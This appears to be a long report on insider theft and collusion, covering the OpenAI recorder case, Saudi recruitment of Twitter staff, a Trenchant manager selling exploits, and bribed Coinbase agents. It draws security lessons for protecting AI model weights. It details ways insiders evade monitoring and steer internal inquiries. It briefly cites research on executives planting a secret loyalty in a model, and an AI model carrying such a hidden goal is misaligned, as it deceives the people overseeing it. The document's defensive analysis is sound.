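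The admission came before the filing about the audio files, and the prosecutors' position on trade secrets has since changed. Parker told the court on 24 November that investigators had "certainly" found evidence of trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Prosecutors have not reported comparable evidence that he acted as a foreign agent. They also complained that the defence was assuming, without support, that the investigation was complete.

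Tse accepted enough of the defence's argument to release Alfozan, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." He was deciding whether Alfozan should wait for trial in jail, not whether he was guilty, and his remark was about the evidence as it stood in November.

### Why the charge is interception

Federal wiretap law makes it a crime to use a device to intercept private speech. Prosecutors do not have to prove why the defendant wanted the recording, whether it contained anything valuable or whether anyone else received it. The law also covers attempts, so prosecutors could convict Alfozan even if nobody ever decrypted the recorder from the television. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

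They will have more difficulty with any recording of a conversation he took part in, because federal law generally allows participants to record a conversation unless they do so to commit another crime or a civil wrong.

The more serious charges require evidence of what he took and for whom. Spoken information can qualify as a trade secret, but prosecutors would have to identify a specific secret in a recording and show that he intended someone other than OpenAI to profit from it. A charge of economic espionage would also require a link to a foreign government, which prosecutors failed to prove against Linwei Ding. To convict him as an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors would have to show that he agreed to act under a foreign government's direction or control. The Twitter employees charged with that offence had passed users' data to Saudi officials, according to the Justice Department's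 *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

Vince Chhabria, the judge who acquitted Ding of economic espionage, held a hearing in Alfozan's case in November, before the filing about the audio files. He expressed concern about keeping Alfozan in custody unless prosecutors disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. In Ding's case, most of the evidence of a link to the Chinese state dated from months after the copying. In their later filing against Alfozan, prosecutors stressed that he was talking to people affiliated with the Saudi government "at the same time" as he was recording. That overlap would avoid the timing gap in Ding's case, but it would not prove that Alfozan made the recordings for them.

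Prosecutors have not specified his motive. In October they wrote that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that "additional serious charges" might follow.

### What would prove collusion

Collusion requires the insider and the outside party to both know that they are cooperating to exploit the insider's access. Contact with foreign officials is not in itself collusion, even when it is frequent and the employee hides it. Proof would usually be evidence that the outside party gave the insider tasks or payment, or that the insider delivered something in return.

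Tasking means that the outsider asked for information or access, or agreed on a plan to get it. A message asking Alfozan to record a particular meeting would be the clearest example, and a list of questions for him to answer would be nearly as clear. In the published messages, the royal contact asks him to come and work in Saudi Arabia, which is a request for his labour rather than for information or access. Alfozan's queries about Saudi ministers are more suspicious. Investigators could compare the dates of those queries with the dates of his WhatsApp messages. A query made soon after an official asked him a matching question would be strong evidence of tasking.

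Payment can be money, a job, protection or anything else of value, provided the outsider gives or promises it in return for the secrets. An AI venture might have wanted Alfozan for his skills alone, so the job offer would count as payment only if it depended on the secrets he could bring from OpenAI. The plane tickets and the bail offer came after his arrest and may have been a reward, but governments may also help citizens in trouble abroad and their families. When an outsider coerces the insider, evidence of a threat takes the place of evidence of payment.

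Delivery means that the secrets reached the outsider, and an upload to a private Dropbox account shows only that they were stored. A link sent to an official, a login from someone else's computer or a copy on a Saudi contact's phone would be much closer to proof of delivery, and Dropbox's access records might reveal some of these.

An agreed task can be enough to show collusion without the rest of this evidence, because an insider who believes in a foreign government's cause may take no money, and an arrest can interrupt a plan before he delivers anything. Payment alone is weaker evidence, since foreign governments also pay people for honest work. Delivery would show collusion if the recipient accepted the material knowing that it came from an insider without the company's permission. An insider who sent a file to an official who had not asked for it and did not want it would have acted alone.

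Prosecutors have published no evidence that a Saudi contact asked for the recordings, paid for them or received them. Collusion is a plausible suspicion based on the evidence public in early December, but a jury has not yet decided whether Alfozan illegally recorded anyone.

### Speech and the controls on weights

No one has publicly alleged that Alfozan sought OpenAI's weights, and the controls that protect weights would not have stopped the recorder. Multi-party authorisation covers sensitive actions on a computer system, not plugging a recorder into a television. An egress limit does not apply to audio that leaves the building on a memory card. Even if the audio were sent over the network, 540 one-hour recordings would total about eight gigabytes (at roughly 15 megabytes per hour of compressed speech), far less than the weights of a large model.

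The conversations could still be valuable. Prosecutors say that meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and the company's dealings with governments. A rival developer could learn which research OpenAI's leaders thought was working. A government negotiating with OpenAI might care more about the company's bargaining position, which it could not learn from the model weights.

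AI tools may have made this kind of eavesdropping easier. Software can transcribe months of audio and search it for a name, where someone once had to spend months listening. The tool that Alfozan allegedly used to look up meetings would also have spared him from asking colleagues, who might have wondered why he wanted to know. OpenAI's staff could have reason to monitor such queries, though an engineer who asks about a meeting room usually has an innocent purpose.

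OpenAI's staff found the recorder by looking behind the television. The Justice Department does not explain what made the staff look, or mention any alert from network monitoring. They found it quickly, about two days after its apparent installation. But if prosecutors are right about the recordings from September, the company had missed several weeks of eavesdropping by then.

### Security changes at OpenAI and in government

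Some of OpenAI's recent security work began before the discovery. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources for the report in The Indian Express. The month before, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI had broken into several employees' ChatGPT accounts without an insider's help and reached some internal systems, including the company's main code repository.

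Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had complained for years about lax security. Anyone with access to the main repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said it has restricted access to sensitive research documents and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. In November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced plans for its "next internal security sprint".

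The government has responded mostly by investigating and prosecuting. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted with the case. FBI Director Kash Patel called the protection of American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the arrest showed the importance of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had already created. None of them announced a new security requirement for AI companies. The measures OpenAI has described concern code, documents and internal tools, and would not have kept a recorder out of a conference room.

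## Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees

An aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince, gave Ahmad Abouammo a luxury watch and sent him $300,000 between December 2014 and January 2016. Abouammo worked at Twitter for the first half of that period and looked up the private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi royal family. According to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*, a San Francisco jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, but he had already left for Saudi Arabia and has never stood trial.

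Twitter was not an AI company, but prosecutors in this case had evidence that is missing from the Ding and Alfozan cases. They could show the jury a foreign official's messages about particular accounts, the insider's searches for those accounts and the official's payments to him.

### From an office tour to a luxury watch

Twitter hired Abouammo, a US citizen, in November 2013 as its media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. His job was to bring prominent people onto the platform and help them once they had joined. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so the company wanted him to be on good terms with the country's elite.

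In June 2014 Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, who managed the prince's personal finances and ran his charitable foundation, MiSK. Afterwards Binasaker asked him to get the prince's account verified, which would give it the blue tick that Twitter then reserved mostly for public figures. More such requests followed, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), and a MiSK employee complained about an account impersonating the prince. Abouammo could not approve any of these requests, but his job was to pass them to colleagues who could.

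In November Ahmed Almutairi, the head of a Saudi social media company, asked Abouammo for a 15-minute meeting. Almutairi introduced himself as an adviser to a senior member of the royal family. Six days after they met, Abouammo contacted Binasaker and suggested a meeting in London. Prosecutors treated Almutairi as a go-between and charged him too. The trial judge, Edward Chen, upheld the conspiracy verdict but called it "somewhat of a close call", because Abouammo's contacts with Almutairi and Alzabarah had plausible innocent explanations.

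In London in December, Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell on Craigslist for $42,000. Twitter did not allow employees to accept gifts worth more than $100. The two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with a large following that posted allegations of corruption in the royal family.

### The account lookups

About a week later Abouammo opened the @mujtahidd account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed staff a user's email address, phone number and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). He viewed the account on six more days over the next ten weeks. On 17 January 2015 Binasaker emailed him a dossier that accused the account's owner of breaking Saudi law by slandering the royal family. Binasaker wrote "as we discussed in london" in the covering note.

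In February Binasaker wrote to Abouammo about a second account, @HSANATT, which was allegedly impersonating a Saudi official. Dealing with impersonators was part of Abouammo's job, but he looked up the owner's email address after Twitter had already suspended the account.

Investigators did not recover the content of the WhatsApp messages between Abouammo and Binasaker. Abouammo later admitted to the FBI that Binasaker had repeatedly asked him to look at @mujtahidd, but he denied sharing any private information. Chen acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had shared it, but found that a rational juror could infer an agreement to do so from the sequence of meetings, emails, lookups and payments.

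The jury convicted Abouammo on one of six wire-fraud counts and acquitted him on the other five. The conviction concerned a message he sent Binasaker in July 2015, after leaving Twitter: "Need anything from Twitter?" Chen suggested that the jury might have found the evidence of fraud insufficient without that message.

### The payments and the false invoice

The first $100,000 arrived in February 2015, the same month Abouammo looked up both accounts. Binasaker wired it to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo withdrew $15,000 on a visit to Lebanon and deposited $10,000 of it in his American account. He then moved more of the money to the United States in transfers of about $10,000, described as "family fund". Chen considered the use of his father's name, the description and the small amounts evidence that Abouammo wanted to hide where the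 money came from.

Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015. He later told the FBI that he left partly because of "mounting pressure" from his contacts in the Saudi government. But he kept helping Binasaker and passed verification requests from Saudi contacts to his former colleagues. In July Binasaker sent another $100,000 to the Lebanese account and apologised for the delay, which suggests that both men regarded the money as already owed. Abouammo replied with an offer of further help from Twitter. A third payment of $100,000 went to his new consulting company in January 2016.

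The defence argued that lavish gifts were normal among wealthy Saudis and that other Twitter employees had broken the $100 rule. One colleague had accepted concert tickets and sports memorabilia from business partners in Russia. Chen answered that those gifts were worth far less and that nobody had suggested the colleague gave confidential information in return. Abouammo had also told the FBI that Saudi gift-givers expected something back.

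Two FBI agents visited Abouammo's home in Seattle in October 2018. He described the watch as "plasticky and cheap" and said it was worth about $500. He also said Binasaker had paid him $100,000 for consulting work after he left Twitter. When the agents asked for proof, he went upstairs to fetch an invoice, and about half an hour later he emailed them one for a year of social media advice. The file's metadata showed he had created it while they waited downstairs.

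### Ali Alzabarah

Abouammo also introduced Binasaker to Alzabarah, who was looking for work in Saudi Arabia. Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer who helped keep Twitter running, and he had access to more user data than Abouammo did.

On 14 May 2015 Alzabarah travelled to Washington to meet Binasaker, who was there with the Saudi delegation to a meeting at Camp David. A week later, the day before Abouammo left Twitter, Alzabarah viewed the @mujtahidd account's data, and he continued to do so until at least September. In a 2019 criminal complaint, the FBI alleged that he had viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015.

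Twitter questioned Alzabarah about @mujtahidd in December 2015. He and his family left for Saudi Arabia the next day, and he found a job at MiSK. A US grand jury indicted him in November 2019. Jurors at Abouammo's trial heard some of the evidence against Alzabarah, but he was not there to answer it, and no court has tested the allegation about the 6,000 accounts. Even if the allegation is correct, it does not establish how many users' details he passed on.

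In October 2026, prosecutors cited his departure when they asked a judge to keep Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, in jail before trial, The Straits Times reported.

### The sentence and the appeals

In December 2022 Chen sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the watch and two of the payments (Justice Department, *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*). Prosecutors had asked for more than seven years, and the defence had asked for probation (Fox 29, *Ex-Twitter employee headed to prison for leaking information to Saudi Arabia*).

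Two years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the convictions. Abouammo had argued that he could not be a foreign agent because Binasaker held no public office. The judges pointed out that the law applies to anyone who agrees to act under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. They wrote that Binasaker was acting for the kingdom, whatever his title, and that Abouammo knew it. They added that Binasaker's 2015 US visa application had described him as an official employed by the royal court.

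This interpretation makes it harder for a government to protect its recruits by working through a charity or a private adviser. The foreign-agent charge also avoids some of the difficulties of the Ding case because prosecutors do not have to show that the information was a trade secret. But an insider's general hope of benefiting a foreign state would not be enough for a conviction.

In a separate memorandum, the appeals court threw out the sentence because Chen had miscalculated the loss to Twitter. The Justice Department lists a resentencing hearing for 26 June 2025, and Abouammo left prison that month.

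The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for the false invoice on 11 June 2026. The justices unanimously held that prosecutors should have tried that charge in Seattle, where he made the document, rather than in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. The court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. The ruling did not affect his convictions for acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud and money laundering.

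### Why the recruitment worked

Twitter paid Abouammo to build relationships with influential Saudis, so his calls, emails and meetings with Binasaker looked like successful work. He told colleagues about his strong relationship with the royal team. Frequent contact with a Saudi official would not alone have made a security officer suspicious.

His access also seems to have been wider than his job needed. He had to examine accounts when public figures asked for verification or complained about impostors, but this rarely required an anonymous critic's phone number. His lawyers said that Profile Viewer displayed private details whenever an employee opened a profile, and argued that nobody could prove he had looked at them. Hiding those details until an employee gave a reason for viewing them would have weakened that defence and might have discouraged the lookups.

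Twitter kept records of the lookups, which later became some of the best evidence at trial. But there is no sign that the records led anyone to question Abouammo while he worked there. Twitter confronted Alzabarah after it was warned in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed him, according to a New York Times report that the Ninth Circuit recounted. Google also found most of Ding's uploads through information from outside its monitoring systems.

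Twitter may not have fixed the problem. Peiter Zatko, its head of security from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that insider threats were "virtually unmonitored" and that about half of its 10,000 employees had access to sensitive live systems and user data. His allegations concern a later period, so they do not show what controls Twitter had in 2015.

Binasaker's requests became more serious in small steps. He first asked for a blue tick, which did Twitter no harm and helped Abouammo do his job. Binasaker then asked for help with an impostor, and later discussed a critic whom he accused of breaking Saudi law. Each request resembled the one before it, so Abouammo never had to make a single obvious decision to become a foreign agent.

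Abouammo received the watch before the first known lookup of @mujtahidd. Accepting it broke Twitter's rules and gave him a secret to keep from his employer and a reason to feel indebted to Binasaker. There is no public evidence that Binasaker threatened to expose him or had planned the whole sequence when he first asked for a blue tick. Gradual recruitment can work without threats or a plan, because a useful business contact can become a source as the requests and rewards grow.

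### What the money bought

If the watch and all three payments were for information about the two accounts, Saudi Arabia paid $171,000 per account. This is a rough figure because Binasaker also got help with verification and an introduction to Alzabarah, who had better access. A government that wanted to find and silence an anonymous critic may have valued the details at far more than this, though they may have been worth much less if the critic had registered with a disposable phone number.

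Chen had treated the $242,000 as a measure of Twitter's loss, reasoning that the Saudi government had been willing to pay that much for the data. The appeals judges rejected this because Abouammo's gain was too weakly connected to the company's loss. The size of a bribe depends mainly on what the employee will accept, which may have little to do with what the information is worth to the buyer or the harm to its owner.

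Much of the potential harm was to people outside the company. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a humanitarian worker, over a satirical Twitter account. The New Republic's *Twitter Is Enabling Saudi Arabia’s Brutal Crackdown on Dissent* describes what may be the same case. It involved Abdulrahman Al Sadhan, an aid worker whom a Saudi court sentenced to 20 years in prison. The Ninth Circuit did not say that Abouammo had looked up the brother's account, so the testimony illustrates the risk to critics whose identities are exposed without establishing that Abouammo's lookups led to the brother's detention.

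A Saudi dissident who used Twitter sued the company for negligence over two employees' theft of his information, but he filed too late, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Saudi Dissident’s Suit Over Twitter Info Theft* (2024).

Developing a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A state could pay an insider a hundred times what Abouammo received and still get a usable copy for much less. AI engineers might demand more than he did, since many are highly paid and have more to lose, but the price would probably not deter a wealthy government.

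### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Abouammo could read a user's record in Profile Viewer, a tool he used for ordinary work. A single phone number was useful by itself and would fit in a text message. A model's weights are much larger, and a small part of them is of little use without the rest. Few jobs require anyone to copy files that large, so an attempt to do so should stand out much more than one extra search in Profile Viewer.

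The gradual approach is therefore harder to apply to model weights. A recruiter can still build trust with small favours, but at some point the insider has to make or enable an unusual transfer, which is unlike any of a partnerships manager's routine tasks. A company can also let only a few people copy the weights while everyone else continues to use the model. Twitter could not restrict access to user records so tightly, because many employees needed to consult them.

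The Twitter case is a closer comparison for algorithmic insights and the answers of restricted models, which an insider can pass on a little at a time. A recruiter could start with a seemingly harmless question and ask for something more sensitive next time. AI companies also employ people to deal with foreign governments, who have as good a reason to talk to officials as Abouammo did.

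## The defence-contractor manager who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian who managed a hacking-tools business from Washington, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing eight software components from his employer and selling them to a Russian broker. In February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The department does not name the employer, but Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) identifies it as Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris.

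Trenchant looks for flaws in widely used software and writes exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into phones and computers. It sells them only to the US government and close allies. Williams's thefts are the closest public precedent for the theft of model weights. The files he took from a restricted network were ones a state would value, and he sold them to a broker whose customers include a government. He admitted the theft and the sale, so his case has fewer gaps than those of Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan.

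### Eight contracts

In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company that buys and resells zero-day exploits. He agreed to sell it a first component for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the facts he admitted in court. In December 2023 he signed a contract for another component worth $2 million.

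Williams sold each component under a separate written contract. Operation Zero paid a first sum once it had confirmed that the code worked, and promised more if the code kept working. An exploit can fail as soon as the maker of the target software fixes the flaw, so the broker also wanted updates. In one contract, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The broker therefore had some interest in Williams keeping his job, where he could see how Trenchant adapted its own tools.

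The Justice Department's charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), has two counts. The first covers the theft of seven trade secrets between April 2022 and June 2025, and the second covers the theft of an eighth between June and 6 August 2025. Williams received $1.3 million from contracts worth up to $4 million, according to the department. Prosecutors sought the forfeiture of his Washington house and 22 watches, seven of them listed as replicas.

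The size of the loss is less certain. The Justice Department says Williams admitted costing his employer $35 million. Zero Day traces that figure to an FBI interview in which he estimated the value of just two of the eight components. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, but the court eventually ordered $11.3 million. Neither figure measures the harm to governments that relied on the tools or to people whose devices the buyers may have attacked. Trenchant and the US intelligence community described the harm in statements that remain sealed.

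### What the broker added

Operation Zero says it buys exploits from developers and resells them to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, 2025). Through such a broker, an insider can sell to a state's supplier without having to find or trust an intelligence officer, and the state can obtain the tools without recruiting anyone.

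The broker also advertised its prices, announcing in September 2023 that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. According to the court papers, the $2 million contract that Williams signed ten weeks later was consistent with a bounty the company had advertised. Like the Chinese talent plan to which Ding applied, a public price list encourages people with valuable knowledge to come forward. But Ding applied for support for a business, while Operation Zero offered cash for a finished product.

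Selling through a broker can also make it harder to prove that a thief meant to supply a government. Williams's lawyer argued that Operation Zero had commercial customers too, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams "knew or intended" that it would resell the tools to any foreign government. The lawyer said they would have brought more serious charges if they had believed otherwise. Prosecutors charged only theft of trade secrets, so they avoided the problem that later undid Ding's espionage convictions.

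Despite the lighter charge, Williams received a prison sentence more than seven times as long as the one Ding received for the theft counts that survived. AliKhan said that stealing from a company that sells intelligence software to governments "necessarily implicates national security".

How much the broker knew is less certain. Williams used a false name, John Taylor, and removed information from the code that would have identified him or Trenchant. Independent researchers legitimately write and sell their own exploits, so Operation Zero might at first have taken him for one of them. In that case, only Williams knew that the sales exploited an insider's access, and the arrangement would not be collusion in the strict sense.

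The US government evidently thinks the broker knew the tools were stolen. On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury announced sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, under the law that the State Department later used against Ding's company. That law applies only to those who knew of the theft, though the government doesn't have to prove this in court. A broker dealing in stolen model weights would find it much harder to claim ignorance, because one person can write an exploit but nobody could plausibly offer the weights of a leading closed model as their own work.

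Williams also lost control of what he sold. He recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written, but still sold Operation Zero at least one more component. The Treasury said the Russian company had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. The Treasury also sanctioned Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang, for allegedly supporting Zelenyuk or doing business with him. The sanctions do not establish that the gang received Trenchant's tools, but they suggest that an insider who sells to a state's supplier cannot assume the files will stay with the state.

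### The suspect in charge of the inquiry

In October 2024, two and a half years after Williams first contacted the broker, the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams had become general manager that month. The company opened an internal inquiry and had him oversee the person conducting it.

The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had connected to the internet from an air-gapped device, one supposed to stay offline. Trenchant gave its findings in November to the FBI, which had begun its own investigation.

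In February 2025 Trenchant summoned one of its developers to its London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. There, Williams told him by video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm, and suspended him. Trenchant later fired him. The developer told TechCrunch that colleagues said the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome.

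Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, the fullest account of the case, reports that prosecutors accused Williams of letting this subordinate take the blame for what Williams had done, which is a narrower accusation than framing him. Given the timing, Williams could have deliberately directed suspicion at him, but the court papers contain no claim that Williams planted evidence or chose the suspect.

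Williams did not need to do either to benefit. A manager who oversees an inquiry can learn whom the investigators suspect and which explanations they have ruled out. He can also discourage a line of questioning by citing cost or staff morale. The police then receive the findings as the company's official account. Even if Williams did none of this, Trenchant could no longer rely on the inquiry's conclusions once it knew that the seller had supervised it.

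He continued to sell, signing a $500,000 contract for the eighth component in June 2025 and sending the component to the broker days before the FBI interviewed him on 2 July. He told the agents that the most likely culprit was someone with access to the secure network who had copied files onto a portable device. He later admitted that he had taken the components this way.

The agents interviewed him again on 6 August. After about an hour they showed him his written contracts with the broker, receipts for the cryptocurrency payments and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. Most of this evidence came from his dealings with the broker, so an inquiry confined to Trenchant's network could easily have missed it.

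Nickolas Sharp's employer, a technology company, made the same mistake as Trenchant by letting him take part in the response to his own crime. Sharp stole gigabytes of the company's data in December 2020. While he was supposedly helping to repair the breach, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded nearly $2 million from the company, according to the Justice Department. He is not known to have had an outside partner, so his case is not one of collusion.

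The mistake is easy to make, because the people who best understand a restricted system are often the ones who can copy from it. An AI company that suspected a theft of its model weights would naturally turn to the engineers who run its storage and to their managers. It would be safer to keep everyone who could have accessed the files, whatever their rank, off the investigation until someone else had cleared them. Investigators could still ask these engineers how the system works without giving them a say in the findings. The investigators would also need to report to someone outside the suspects' chain of command, such as the board or the parent company.

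### One person whom every safeguard trusted

Trenchant kept its exploits on an air-gapped network, which an outsider could not reach over the internet, and had systems to detect theft. An AI company cannot fully copy these strong defences for a model in public use, because the servers that hold the weights have to answer requests from outside.

The defences failed to stop Williams because he was a trusted insider. He had "super user" access, which let him view all the data, activity and logs on the network. He copied components onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney.

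Access restrictions did not stop the manager because he had access, and monitoring was weak against someone who could see what it recorded. No one has publicly alleged that he altered the logs. He may not have needed to if copying files looked like a normal part of his work.

The remedy is to divide that trust, so that anyone who can copy the most sensitive files neither controls the records of who copied them nor manages the person who reviews those records. Multi-party authorisation would have forced Williams to deceive or recruit a colleague each time he made a copy, but only if the rule had applied to him.

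Background checks would probably have reassured Williams's employer, because he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, in a section that tested security products for government networks. In 2016 he joined one of the companies that became Trenchant. He first contacted the broker about six years later, so screening when he was hired could not have uncovered a plan he had not yet formed.

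He told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020, and his brother wrote that he was under financial pressure. Prosecutors blamed greed, pointing out that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, including over $775,000 in 2024. These explanations could both be true, since he spent over $700,000 on holidays and could have had money troubles despite his high income. Concern for his mental health might have led someone to intervene earlier, but burnout is far too common to be a useful sign of theft.

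Williams made less from his crimes than from his job, and the price of the first component was under a third of his 2024 pay. High salaries may therefore not be enough to keep AI engineers honest, and a foreign government may not need to offer a well-paid insider a very large sum.

### Executives

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for scrutiny. Their paper is about tampering with models, but the powers it describes would also help with theft. Senior leaders may be able to override controls, explain away unusual access and influence the internal reviews meant to catch them. Williams had the opportunity to influence such a review as soon as the leak came to light.

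Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to grow if a company suddenly develops a much more capable model. A chief executive might then instil a secret loyalty in it and use it to sway public policy or advance personal interests. They cite the frauds at Theranos and Enron, and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, as precedents for powerful people with too little accountability. Those scandals are good evidence that executives can defeat internal oversight, but weaker evidence about collusion, because their leaders were not stealing from their companies for a foreign government.

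Williams also needed technical access, which let him copy the files. He had been selling components for two and a half years before he became general manager, and the promotion then put him in charge of the inquiry. An executive without such access would have to ask an engineer to copy the files, which would create a witness.

Companies can reduce the risk by not granting access on the basis of rank. A chief executive may need to decide who can reach the weights but rarely needs access to them. The rule would have to apply even when executives say a matter is urgent, since an exception would give them the override that Banerjee and Aarne worry about. Staff who refuse an executive's request for access would also need a way to report it to someone the executive cannot fire.

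### What would differ with model weights

Williams's lawyer stressed that the exploits were unclassified "commercial products". Model weights are also a company's commercial property, even though a state might want them. In both cases, a private employer has to protect something of national importance from its own staff.

The size of the weights would make the theft easier to notice, and the hardware needed to run them would leave a broker with fewer customers. But weights do not stop working when a software maker fixes a flaw, so a buyer could pay once and never contact the insider again. Investigators would then have fewer messages and payments to find.

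The theft of model weights might also stay hidden for longer. Trenchant learned of the leak because a component of one of its products turned up with a foreign broker. A broker that resold weights widely would risk the same exposure. But a government that bought them for its own use could run the model on its own computers, where the developer would have no reason to look.

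## Criminal groups that pay company staff for access

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents abroad to copy customers' details. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet, and Coinbase refused to pay. They had sought out staff to bribe, whereas Peter Williams had himself offered his employer's hacking tools to a broker. The case shows how a criminal group recruits insiders and tries to make money from what they take, although the stolen records were not AI secrets.

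### The Coinbase breach

Coinbase received a demand by email on 11 May. In a filing to the US financial regulator four days later, Coinbase (2025) said the sender appeared to have paid several contractors or employees outside the United States to collect information from systems they used for work. These workers took customers' names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories, along with some internal documents and training material. They did not get passwords or the private keys that control customers' cryptocurrency.

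The records helped criminals impersonate Coinbase. A caller who knows a customer's balance and recent transactions can claim to have spotted fraud and persuade the customer to move their money to a "safe" wallet that the caller controls.

In a filing reproduced by the newsletter writer Molly White, Coinbase told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 69,461 people. The company first estimated the cost at between $180 million and $400 million. The top of that estimate appears in some later reports as the actual cost. Coinbase paid $311.2 million in 2025 for customer reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to the annual filing in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That is more than 15 times the ransom, but paying the ransom would not have recovered the money customers had already lost, and the criminals could have kept a copy of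 the data.

Coinbase instead offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. Its letter to customers, *Notice of Data Breach*, also promised a new support centre in the United States and more spending on detecting insider threats.

The company says its monitoring had already detected agents opening records without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them. It concluded only after the email that these incidents were part of a single campaign to recruit agents.

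### The agents and their employer

*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reported that at least some of the agents worked for TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company that has supplied support staff to Coinbase since 2017. In January 2025 TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase at its centre in Indore, India. TaskUs says that it found only two employees who stole data, and that the criminals who recruited them also targeted Coinbase's other suppliers.

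Customers suing TaskUs allege a much larger conspiracy. According to Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, they claim in their complaint that an employee in Indore began stealing records in September 2024 and recruited colleagues with an accomplice's help, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. Coinbase dates the breach to 26 December, months after the thefts allegedly began.

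TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit" and says the criminals also targeted Coinbase's own employees. A federal judge threw out some of the claims in July 2026 (Perera, 2026, *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*), but that ruling does not establish whether the account of the conspiracy is true.

In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent. He wrote, "Another one down and more still to come" (The Week, 2025). His post did not name the breach, but Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) links the arrest to it.

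A year later, US prosecutors charged a 21-year-old man with helping to steal more than $6 million from Coinbase customers by impersonating support staff. CoinGape's *US DOJ Charges 21-Year-Old Over Alleged $6M+ Crypto Theft* describes the same kind of scam but does not link him to the bribed agents.

### A million-dollar offer at Tesla

In the summer of 2020, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, travelled to the United States to recruit an employee at Tesla's battery plant in Nevada. He offered the employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network, according to the Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021). The malware would have copied data that Kriuchkov and his partners could use to extort money from Tesla.

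Kriuchkov and the employee met several times, but the employee contacted the FBI, which arrested Kriuchkov on 22 August, according to International Business Times' *Russian Offers Employee $1M In Bitcoin To Install Malware*. The attack never took place. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty to conspiracy in March 2021. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2021) dates the plot from 15 July to the day of his arrest.

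The Tesla employee refused to cooperate, so there was no collusion. But the plan resembles a theft of model weights more than the Coinbase breach does. The Coinbase agents copied the records themselves, so the criminals could get only what those agents could see. The Tesla employee would have let in malware to do the copying. In the same way, an AI company insider without access to the weights could help criminals steal them, provided the malware could spread from the insider's computer to the systems that store the weights.

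### The screenshots from CrowdStrike

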